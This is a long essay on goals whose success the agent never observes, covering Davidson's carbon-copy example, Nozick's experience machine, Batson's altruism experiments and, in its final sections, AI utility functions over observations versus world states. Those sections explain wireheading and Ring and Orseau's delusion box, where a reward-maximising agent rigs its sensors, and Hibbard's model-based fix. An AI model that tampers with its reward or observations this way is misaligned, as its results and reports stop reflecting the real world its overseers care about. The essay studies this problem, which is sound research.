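Kneer agrees with Davidson that the man acts intentionally, but argues that he also knows what he is doing. Kneer rejects the premise that knowledge requires confidence. According to externalism, facts that a believer is unaware of, such as the reliability of the process that produced her belief, can justify that belief. An unconfident examinee who reliably gives the right answer may therefore know it. By the same standard, a man who reliably makes ten copies when he tries can know that he is making them, whatever he thinks of his chances. Someone trying to make exactly 57 legible copies from a stack of 100 would almost certainly fail. If she succeeded, it would be by luck, so on this account she would not have known that she was succeeding, even if she had been confident.

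Timing is also a problem. If the future is open while the man writes, it may not yet be true that he will succeed, and nobody can know what is not true. Kneer answers that we can judge knowledge in retrospect. On a sunny day, we can say that someone with good grounds knew yesterday that it would be sunny. Once the tenth copy is finished, we can say that the man knew he was making ten. Kneer's account seems to imply that if nobody ever looks at the copies, the man may have known he was making ten even though nobody will ever be in a position to say so.

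Kneer offers little evidence about ordinary judgments. He cites a 2007 study by Mele and Cushman as suggesting that whether people call an act intentional may depend only on its actual chance of success, not on the agent's confidence. He adds that people's judgments about knowledge and justification also followed the actual chance in his own preliminary results, but he gives no figures.

A larger body of data, however, suggests that people will call an action intentional even when they think the agent doesn't know he is succeeding. Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, gave 250 American adults stories about skilled people who could not see their results. In one, Andy makes 92 per cent of his basketball free throws. Lightning cuts the power as the ball leaves his hands, and thunder drowns out the sound, but the ball goes in. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants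 across the five stories gave an average rating of 5.06 to the statement that the agent acted intentionally and 2.38 to the statement that he knew he was succeeding. In a miniature golf story, the average rating for acting intentionally was 4.40, not reliably above the midpoint.

A second study, of habits such as locking the front door while thinking about something else, found a smaller gap, with averages of 4.88 and 3.32. Vekony and colleagues do not claim that such judgments refute Anscombe. The basketball story describes Andy as "completely unaware" of whether he sank the shot, which nearly tells participants that he doesn't know. Still, his 92 per cent success rate did not persuade them that he knew, although Kneer's account suggests it would.

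Other experiments suggest that knowledge does matter to these judgments. In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) report that epistemic luck, meaning luck in having a true belief, seemed to undermine both know-how and intentional action. In one such case, someone in a place full of toy guns happens to pick up a real one and hits a target with it. Kirley's intuition, however, is that this person hits the target intentionally. The two sets of experiments need not conflict, because Andy can't see where the ball went but isn't lucky to be right about how to throw it.

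### A case with more control

Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue that the man in Davidson's example may seem to succeed by luck because the example does not make his control clear. They replace him with the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, when the average player batted .263. If Pujols swings with exquisite control, believes that he is getting a hit, and gets one, Shepherd and Carter think that he gets the hit intentionally. But they think he does not know during the swing that he is getting it, because he could so easily have been wrong. In their view, intentional action is compatible with more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is.

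Several of the replies to Davidson do not work for this case. Pujols is confident, so dropping the confidence requirement makes no difference. Appealing to reliability does not help either, since Shepherd and Carter suggest that a source of knowledge would have to be right closer to 90 per cent of the time to be reliable enough. Small holds that an agent who knows what he is doing can fail only through "some accident", but a batter who fails in most of his attempts is not failing by accident.

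The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has proposed a weaker condition, which requires the agent to know only that success is sufficiently likely. Shepherd and Carter answer with the example of a pessimistic basketball player who thinks her shot has about a 25 per cent chance of going in when it has a 50 per cent chance. She can sink it intentionally even though her belief about the odds is false.

Kirley suggests that some of Shepherd and Carter's sporting examples may not be intentional actions, because the player cannot know in advance what an opponent will do. But a golfer has no such opponent. By Shepherd and Carter's figures, a professional sinks an eight-foot putt a little over half the time, about as often as anyone calls a coin toss correctly. It is natural to call only the putt intentional because only the putt depends on skill, a difference that the odds alone cannot explain.

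### Varying the case

The table assumes that the agent succeeds each time. The disagreements are mostly about cases with a single attempt.

| Case | Can he correct a failure? | Does success show skill? | Is it intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He checks the copies and redoes any that are faint | Yes | Yes | Both sides say yes |
| He has one attempt and checks later | No | If he knows how to make ten at once | Disputed |
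| He has one attempt and can never check | No | If he knows how to make ten at once | Disputed |
| He has one attempt with a one in ten chance | No | Depends on the source of the odds | Disputed if skill matters |
| He buys a winning lottery ticket | No | No | Both sides say no |

Checking later makes no difference if the man cannot then make more copies. He learns what he did, but his skill and doubts while writing were the same whether or not he checks afterward. The father in Davidson's example, who never learns what became of his children, is in this respect in the same position as a copier who checks the next morning.

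Two people with the same one in ten chance of success can differ in how much control they have over the result. Mark McGwire, the most frequent home-run hitter in the major leagues, hit one about every 10.6 at-bats. Shepherd and Carter are inclined to say that a great batter hits home runs intentionally, but they base their argument on ordinary hits because critics may think home runs are too rare to count as intentional. By contrast, if a faulty stack of paper let the marks through one time in ten however the man pressed, he would have no more control over the result than a lottery player.

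According to Kirley and to Shepherd and Carter, whether a success is intentional or a fluke therefore depends on control. The chance to correct mistakes affects whether the man can know, before he has made ten copies, that he is making them. His confidence affects whether he knows this only if knowledge requires confidence, which Kneer denies.

The copier could have acquired know-how by practising on smaller stacks and checking the results. With an untestable goal, practice couldn't show which methods work, so a success would look more like the chess player's lucky guess.

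### Trying, intending and knowing

Davidson wrote that the copier knows only that he is trying to make ten copies. He is trying as long as he acts with the aim of making them. It is less clear whether he also intends to make them. Paul Grice observed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", and some philosophers conclude that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it.

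The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives apparent counterexamples to the claim that intending to do something requires believing that one is doing it or will do it. A person recovering from paralysis tries to clench an anaesthetised hand behind her back and succeeds without believing that she is clenching it. A forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work but does not believe that he will. Gilbert Harman and David Velleman hold that an agent who lacks the belief intends only to try. But a person making ten carbon copies who intended only to try would have done everything he intended even if all ten sheets came out blank.

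Michael Bratman separates intending from trying for another reason. Suppose someone throws a dart at each of two targets, knowing that a hit on either will make the other drop out of reach. He can sensibly try for both. If he hits one, he hits it intentionally, but he could not consistently have intended to hit both. Bratman concludes that the thrower intended to try for each target, and that his desire to hit it guided his throw. Others reply that people can have partial intentions, just as they can have partial beliefs.

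Davidson kept a weaker link between action and knowledge. He thought that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description, such as pressing hard on the page. Anscombe's defenders can accept this, so both sides can agree that the father knows that he is writing a will and that he is trying to provide for his children by writing it. They disagree about whether he will have provided for his children intentionally if the money reaches them after his death.

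## Wanting an outcome and wanting to believe in it

Suppose a father wants to provide for his children, and his money reaches them after his death. His desire is fulfilled, but he is not alive to feel satisfied. A desire is fulfilled if the thing a person wanted happens, while felt satisfaction is the pleasure or relief that comes from believing it has happened.

People usually find out what happens to the things they care about, so fulfilment and satisfaction tend to occur together, but either can occur alone. In Wentworth's example, a false report that the missing person is happy would satisfy the friend without fulfilling the hope. If the missing person is happy but no report ever arrives, the hope is fulfilled and the friend feels no satisfaction.

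A person can want someone to be happy, or want to believe that someone is happy. Most people probably want both, and it is hard to tell how much each matters to them, because the surest way to keep believing that someone is happy is usually to make that person happy. Philosophers have tried to separate the two wants with imaginary cases, and psychologists with experiments.

### Does an unseen success make anyone better off?

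In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. Retellings usually set the meeting on a train and add that Parfit never learns of the recovery.

The recovery clearly fulfils Parfit's wish, but it may not make his own life go better. On the simplest desire theory of well-being, people are better off whenever one of their desires is fulfilled, whatever it is about. The recovery would then benefit Parfit even though he is not thinking of the stranger when it happens. He found this implausible and rejected the theory.

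One way to avoid the result is to accept what philosophers call the experience requirement, that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it affects that person's experience. The requirement is appealing because a person's well-being seems to belong to that person, and the stranger's recovery doesn't change Parfit's body, mood or prospects. It also removes a puzzle about timing. If the father's children prosper because of his will, anyone who rejects the requirement has to say when he benefits. Either his life improves after it has ended, or it was already going better because of something that had not yet happened.

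The best-known argument against the experience requirement concerns deception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. If they are all deceiving him for their own gain and he never finds out, his experiences are the same as if his beliefs were true. The requirement therefore implies that he is equally well off either way, which is hard to accept. Thomas Nagel, in his essay "Death" (1970), argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad for them, not the other way round.

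Ordinary opinion does not settle whether an event people never experience can make their lives go worse. Weijers (2013) remarks in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that people without philosophical training answer this question confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, which would include the businessman's desire to be loved but not the wish for the stranger's recovery. He adds the case of an exiled parent who never learns that his children's lives have gone badly, partly because of how he raised them. On this view, their misfortune is bad for him because he wanted to be a good parent. Alice's wish for someone in Africa to survive malaria would not count towards her well-being, but her wish for her own donation to save someone might. The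 distinction is awkwardly fine, because anyone who wants the stranger to recover could just as easily want to live in a world where the stranger recovers, and that desire is partly about one's own life.

Another option is to require both experience and truth. Weijers mentions a theory by Fred Feldman that adjusts a pleasure's value according to whether what the person is pleased about is true. Parfit takes no pleasure in a recovery he has not heard of, so he gains nothing from it. The deceived businessman takes pleasure in falsehoods, so he is worse off than he thinks. If the father took pleasure in thinking his children would be secure, that pleasure could count for more because they later were.

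None of these theories limits what a person can aim at. A donor could pay for the stranger's treatment while agreeing that she herself will be no better off if the stranger recovers and she never hears about it. The experience requirement would limit people's aims only if they pursued nothing but their own good.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised it in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the later version, friendly beings from another galaxy offer people a machine that can give them any experience they like, such as the experience of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. Anyone who enters stays for life and forgets having entered. Everyone gets the same offer, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

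Nozick's experience machine produces evidence of an outcome without the outcome, as does the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent choose what it observes without changing the world. A person in the machine believes she has written a great poem, but there is no poem. If people wanted only experiences, they should enter, because the machine's experiences are better than ordinary life's. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he concluded that they want to do certain things, not just to feel as though they are doing them.

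Philosophers have mostly used the case to argue against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. That argument requires a step from what people want to what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this step is not deductively valid, since most people might value something that has no value in itself. The argument has to be that reality's own value best explains why reality matters to so many people. The claim that people want more than experiences does not need this step, but it depends on why they refuse.

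Weijers put Nozick's case to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer. Some people, for example, worry that the machine might break down, although Nozick's machine works perfectly. Others in the study wrote answers such as "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". Such answers also mistake the terms, which makes them poor evidence about well-being, but they are rather good evidence about what people want. Inside the machine, these students would have felt that they were meeting all their responsibilities, and they did not regard that feeling as a substitute for meeting them.

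### Reversing the choice

People might also refuse because they prefer to keep whatever life they have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and that they could now leave it. A third read that they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, and 87 per cent of them chose to stay. Another third read that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half of them chose to stay. The rest read nothing about their real lives and divided almost evenly. In a further version, which emphasised that real life would be unlike anything they had known, 59 per cent chose to stay.

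De Brigard attributes these choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The status quo is reality in Nozick's version and the machine in the reversed version. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives an everyday example of the bias. Experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and offered to swap it for the other, and only about 10 per cent accepted. People also tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. De Brigard concludes that refusing Nozick's offer is not evidence that people value contact with reality. His later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

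Cova and colleagues repeated De Brigard's study for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018) and reported replicating its main finding. The replication strengthens the evidence that people make these choices, but it does not show that status quo bias explains them.

The prison result is the weakest evidence for that explanation. Only 3 of 24 students chose reality in that version, but someone who cares a great deal about reality might still not accept a lifetime in prison to have it. The Monaco result is stronger evidence. Half the students stayed, even though a millionaire's life there is real and presumably pleasant, which gave them reasons of both reality and pleasure to leave.

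The students who chose to stay in the machine may have been thinking of their friends and families. Weijers reports Smith's (2011) criticism that the reversed version treats relationships differently from Nozick's original, which may exaggerate the apparent bias. Staying need not be irrational if leaving means losing everyone one knows. But if those friends were only simulations, the students who stayed were choosing to go back to believing in people who did not exist. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that people can prefer a false belief to the truth.

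Weijers tried to eliminate status quo bias. He asked students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must choose one for good, and he will not remember choosing. Of the students, 54.5 per cent recommended the machine. The sample was 77 students according to Weijers's notes, which fits that percentage, but 82 according to a later paper.

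Status quo bias may account for only part of the change from Nozick's case to this one. In an earlier round, Weijers compared the half-and-half story with one in which Boris is a stranger considering the machine. The machine was favoured by 75 of 124 students (about 60 per cent) in the half-and-half story and 45 of 93 (about 48 per cent) in the other. Asking about a stranger was therefore enough to bring opinion close to an even split, even when he had no history in the machine.

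In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 71 per cent chose reality. When they offered a pill that would produce similarly pleasant experiences, 53 per cent took it. A pill is less strange than a machine, which may explain some of the difference. It also leaves people in touch with the world, so they can still write a poem or bring up children, and will merely feel better while doing so. People who want real outcomes as well as pleasure therefore have much less to lose from the pill.

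### When pleasure is equal

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that someone who values reality could still recommend the machine to Boris, because his life in it would be far more enjoyable than his real one. That person might think reality matters but a large amount of pleasure matters more. This would also explain why many more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. It does not explain why half of them turned down Monaco, so attachment to the familiar probably also has some effect.

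Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life and had enjoyed both equally in the past. In this version, the machine could not malfunction and Boris had to choose. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said the real life would be best for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

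| Choice offered | Study | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for oneself | Weijers | 66 of 79 (84%) |
| A shorter version of Nozick's case | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Leave the machine for prison | De Brigard | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Leave the machine for Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Machine or reality for Boris, machine more pleasant | Weijers | 45.5% |
| Machine or reality for Boris, equally pleasant | Rowland | 73 of 81 (90%) |

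The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants explained their choices and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, they should also have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

A more serious difficulty is that people give up no pleasure by choosing reality in this version. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still recommend the real life, because it is just as pleasant and has a small chance of being better in some other way. The encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem. Rowland's result therefore shows a preference for reality, but doesn't show that the preference is strong. Weijers's version, in which people must choose between pleasure and reality, suggests that many would give reality up for enough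 pleasure, at least when choosing for a stranger.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments affect such comparisons, because a real life can do some good in the world and a simulated one cannot. If so, people may recommend the real life for its effects on others and not for Boris's own sake. That would weaken the case against hedonism but not the case for unobservable goals, since a person who cares about those effects wants something that no experience could supply.

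### Helping without hearing the result

Refusing an imaginary machine has no real consequences, so it is useful to see how people behave when they believe their choices do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* includes a story about Thomas Hobbes giving money to a beggar. Asked why, he said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. If Hobbes had cared only about his own distress, he might have relieved it just as well by crossing the road.

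In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is another person's welfare and egoistic if its ultimate goal is one's own. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. People are usually pleased when they get what they want, but Batson and Shaw point out that this pleasure can be a consequence of reaching the goal rather than the goal itself.

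To discover which of a person's two goals is ultimate, an observer has to find a situation in which the person can reach one without the other. In Batson and Shaw's example, Suzie is unusually attentive one morning to her wealthy colleague Frank. She may like him, or she may hope he will take her to a concert. At lunchtime her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John, so Frank now knows that she was after the concert.

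The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues applied this method to Hobbes's explanation. Participants watched a person who seemed to be reacting badly to a series of electric shocks, and they could offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. Some knew that if they refused they would have to keep watching, and others knew that they would see no more. Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments with this design. People who felt mainly distress helped less when they could stop watching, while people who felt mainly empathy, meaning sympathy or compassion for the victim, helped at a high rate either way. The second group was not satisfied with looking away, which would have hidden the suffering from them without reducing it.

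In 1989, Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed a subtler egoistic explanation, that empathic people help in order to share the other person's joy at getting better. Batson and his colleagues call this the empathic-joy hypothesis. A helper can share that joy only if she finds out about the improvement. So if the hypothesis is right, people who feel empathy should help no more than those who do not when neither expects to learn the outcome.

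Smith and colleagues tested this by varying whether helpers expected feedback. In the original comparison, empathy increased helping with or without feedback, which counts against their hypothesis. But a check suggested that they had not succeeded in creating high and low empathy. When they regrouped participants by how much more empathy than distress each reported, empathy made no difference to helping among those who expected no feedback. Batson and Shaw doubt that measure, but they also say they have little confidence in the results as a whole.

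*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (Batson et al., 1991) reports three experiments. In the first, the researchers led participants to feel either high or low empathy for a young woman in need and gave them a chance to help her. Some participants believed they would later hear how she was getting on if they helped, and others believed they would not. The results were consistent with the view that empathy makes people want the woman to be better off, whether or not they will hear about it, and did not follow the pattern that the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts.

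In the other two experiments, participants had no chance to help. They chose between hearing a second interview with the person in need and hearing an interview with someone else. Before choosing, they read what they believed were expert estimates of a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that the person's situation would have improved by then. If empathic people want to share in good news, more of them should choose the second interview as the chance of improvement increases. Batson and Shaw report no such trend among people with high empathy in either experiment, though these people were more likely than people with low empathy to want to hear from the person again. The only hint of the trend was among people with low empathy, and it was only marginally significant.

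This choice of interviews is indirect evidence about altruism. A person who wanted only the other's welfare would have no use for news she could not act on, just as the health worker has no use for a temperature reading that arrives after delivery. Wanting the news even when it will probably be bad shows some kind of concern, but that concern may be a wish to end one's own uncertainty. The first experiment bears more directly on unobservable goals because it measured what people did for someone whose improvement they would never hear about.

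In the first experiment of *Mood Effects of Unsuccessful Helping* (Batson and Weeks, 1996), participants failed at a task that would have helped someone, and some had a good excuse for failing. Among these, people with low empathy felt little worse afterwards, whereas people with high empathy felt substantially worse. In the second experiment, participants succeeded at the task, but this did not relieve the other person's need. Again, only those with high empathy felt much worse.

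These results count against the idea that empathic people help mainly to feel good about themselves, since completing the task, or failing through no fault of their own, should have been enough for that. The results are still consistent with empathic joy, because someone who had been looking forward to sharing the other person's relief would also be disappointed when no relief came.

### Egoistic motives that remain

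The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues offered a different egoistic explanation in 1987. They proposed that seeing someone suffer makes an empathic person sad, and that she helps in order to feel better. If this is right, the extra helping should disappear when she expects something else to cheer her up. Batson and Shaw describe two experiments in which participants expected such an experience and the extra helping remained. Schaller and Cialdini claimed that a similar experiment supported their own view but admitted that the evidence was weak.

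Cialdini later argued that empathic helpers come to see part of themselves in the other person, so that in helping the other they are partly helping themselves. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997), in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?*, maintain that this overlap explains helping that requires sacrifice, and that empathy itself leads at best to superficial helping. Withholding feedback does not test this explanation, since people look after their own interests without needing to be told the result. The philosopher Joshua May objects to the explanation on conceptual grounds. One difficulty is that a person who volunteers to take another's electric shocks must know which of them will feel the pain. If she still wants to spare the other, it is unclear why her motive should count as self-interest.

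It is also somewhat unclear how the experiments changed participants' empathy. Experimenters often tried to vary it by telling some participants to imagine how the victim felt and others to remain objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) that the instruction to imagine may do little, and that the instruction to be objective lowers empathy. The comparisons may therefore show the effects of suppressing ordinary concern for others rather than the effects of heightened concern.

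Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that the experiments left egoistic explanations open. A person who stops watching the shocks may expect the memory to trouble her, so leaving the room would not be an escape. Batson replied in *Unto Others: A Service... and a Disservice* (2000) that earlier experiments had ruled out every explanation they offered. But some egoistic explanations remain untested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as surprising that Batson and his collaborators never explored the possibility that helpers fear punishment from God, who would know about a refusal even if nobody else did.

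Withholding feedback from a helper doesn't stop her from believing that her help will work, or from enjoying that belief. Batson and colleagues separated helping from hearing the result, but not from this private confidence. To do that, an experimenter would need to offer a choice between a real improvement that the helper will believe never happened and an imaginary improvement that she will believe is real. Someone who wants the woman to recover should choose the real improvement, while someone who wants only to believe in her recovery should choose the imaginary one.

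An egoist could still say that the helper rejects the second offer because she finds the thought of abandoning the woman unpleasant at the moment of choosing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that people may refuse Nozick's machine partly to avoid the distress of choosing to enter it. This may be partly true, since people do avoid immediate discomfort. But both offers leave the helper's later beliefs under her control, and the second gives her the more pleasant ones. If she is distressed anyway, it is because of what would happen to the woman, and the egoist still has to explain why that would distress someone who cares only about her own experiences.

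## Utility over the world and utility over observations

A helper may want a woman to recover, or want only to believe that she has. A utility function makes this difference explicit through its input. A world-based utility function takes states of the world as input, whether or not the agent sees them, while an observation-based one takes the agent's own observations.

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes four possible inputs to a utility function: actions, observations, states of the environment, and internal states of the agent, such as memories. It draws a boundary between the agent and its environment, which actions cross going out and observations cross coming in.

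| Input to utility | Example of an agent | What the agent cares about |
|---|---|---|
| World states | Paperclip maximiser | How many paperclips exist |
| Observations | Video game player | The score it sees |
| Internal states | Meditation bot | Inner peace |
| Actions | Twitch-bot | Twitching |

An agent can combine these. For example, someone who wants to do as much good as possible but refuses to lie to achieve it cares about both world states and actions. The essay classes people who would enter Nozick's experience machine as observation-based.

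For an agent choosing a single action a, the expected utilities are

World-based: V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · u(s)

Observation-based: V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · Σ_o P(o | s) · u(o)

Both agents start from the same beliefs about which state s the action will lead to. The world-based agent values that state directly, while the observation-based agent predicts what it will observe in that state and values the observation. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is observation-based, since its reward is a number it receives as part of its observation.

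If every state produced a distinct observation, and the agent could not change this, a designer could translate a utility function over states into one over observations, and vice versa. The choice matters once the agent can interfere with its own sensors. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent. The agent has to win if its utility depends on the board, but if its utility depends on a reward signal, a sufficiently intelligent agent could alter its sensors so that they always report a win. Researchers call this wireheading, after an experiment in which rats neglected food to press a bar that stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains.

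### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this worry into a formal argument. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

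Ring and Orseau's delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. It runs a program d that turns each real observation into the one the agent receives. At every step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and d. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to always report the maximum reward.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that its environment contains a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Then

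value of using the box > p · 1

value of not using it < p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p(1 − r̄)

The second line is generous to honest work, because it supposes that an agent with no box would earn the maximum reward at every step. Even so, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1 − p(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may need to be about 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure as the argument requires.

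They make a similar argument about an agent that has to reach a goal once and recognises success by its observations. The value of success halves with each step of delay. Suppose the agent could fake the necessary observations in three steps, but reaching the goal honestly would take ten. Reaching it honestly is then worth 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least p · 2⁻³, so the agent will use the box if p is above 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8 per cent). An agent that gets utility from predicting its observations will also use the box, because it can program the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

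The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It gets utility from observations that rule out possible environments, and it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised, since people will want agents for many other purposes.

An agent that has taken over its own reward need not become passive. It can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it still sees its surroundings. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its rewards are already at the maximum and it can lose them only if something changes its program.

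Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard also notes that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. He still accepts that self-delusion is a real problem for agents whose utility depends only on observations, and he proposes a different kind of utility function to avoid it.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

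Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its history, choosing the program q that maximises

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that the model q would produce the observations in history h, given the agent's actions. ρ(q) is a prior that favours short programs. The agent then computes expected utility over that model's hidden states, as Hibbard does for the dogs in his kitchen.

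The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to the model's variables by name. In Hibbard's solution, the designer supplies a description, which the agent later matches to something in the model. The agent's only aim during a training period is to learn how its environment works, after which it switches to its permanent utility function.

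His main example is a world with three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. They change at each step as follows:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.
- r takes the value that s had.
- v takes the value that r had.

The agent sees s and v but never r. It also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces what it sees with any two values it chooses. At each step the agent names a value, and its utility is 1 if that value equals r, the unobserved environment variable, and 0 otherwise.

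To match this description to r, the agent first has to discover that r exists. The two visible variables usually repeat a seven-step cycle, but two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps by themselves. When the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached had the switch stayed off. Something the agent cannot see must therefore store the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

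After training, the agent can track r by watching s, because r copies the value that s had one step earlier. While the switch is off, the agent can always name r correctly. If it turns the switch on, it has to predict s from the rules, and each step brings another 1 per cent chance of a reversal it will not see. Its estimate of r is right with probability 0.99 after one step without looking, about 0.96 after seven steps and 0.72 after seventy. After several hundred, it is practically guessing. Turning on the switch gains the agent nothing, since its utility doesn't depend on what it sees, so it leaves the switch off.

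In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict the next value of an observable variable s, which stays fixed for four steps at a time and then takes a random value. An agent that keeps watching s will be right on three steps out of four and on half of the rest, so its average utility is 0.875. If it blocks its view with the delusion box, the average falls to 0.5.

A small change to the utility function would reverse this choice. Suppose the agent earned utility when its prediction matched its next *observation*. It could then predict anything, set the box to display that value, and be right every time.

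| What the prediction has to match | Average utility without the box | Average utility with the box |
|---|---|---|
| The actual value of s | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The value the agent observes | 0.875 | 1 |

An agent that leaves the box alone gets the same score under either utility function, so a designer who observed it only before it found the box could not tell which function it had.

An agent that can rewrite its own program might still give itself a utility function that the box would satisfy. Hibbard proves that it will not if its discounting stays constant, the environment can neither read nor change its program, and the agent rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any rewrite by its present utility function, and by that standard a future self with different aims is no improvement. Hibbard notes that this proof applies to agents with any utility function, so an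 observation-based agent would likewise not adopt a world-based one.

### Where the reply stops

Hibbard demonstrates his approach with examples but does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter give a short general proof for an agent making a single choice. They split the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else. If utility depends only on everything else, the condition of the sensors does not affect expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by deluding itself.

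They also show why the proof needs that condition. A sensor is a physical object, so its reading is part of the state of the world. A designer could write a utility function that takes the whole state of the world as input and returns whatever number the reward sensor displays. This function would be defined over the world, but the agent would still rig the sensor. A utility function over the world therefore protects an agent from self-delusion only if it ignores the parts of the world that merely provide the agent with evidence.

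An agent that gains nothing from the delusion box may still have no reason to avoid it. Hibbard's agent avoids the box because it needs to keep observing its environment, and Hibbard points out that this need disappears in a deterministic world. If the chance of a reversal were zero instead of 1 per cent, the agent could calculate every future value of r once it had learned the rules and the current state. It would then lose nothing by blocking its view, and would be indifferent to the box. An agent with an untestable goal also has nothing to lose by blocking its view, unless it needs its observations for something else.

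The designer's description has to match exactly one thing in the learned model. "The environment variable that is not observed" would fail in a world with no hidden variables or more than one. Hibbard suggests "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" as a more realistic utility function, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health. Working out what such a description refers to is a separate problem. Hibbard admits that his approach won't work in every environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that match. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a model-based utility function.

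The agent may also learn the wrong model. If the random reversals of s happened to coincide with one of the agent's actions during training, the agent might conclude that the action caused them. Hibbard replies in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he says, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. But some errors are much less conspicuous, because an agent could have an excellent model of everything it needs for survival and a poor model of the one hidden variable its utility depends on.

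### Judging a plan by present beliefs

Hibbard's agent computes its utility from its history because it has nothing else to compute from. This seems to undermine the distinction between utility over the world and utility over observations, because the agent could apparently raise its utility by arranging a better history, just as an observation-based agent arranges better observations.

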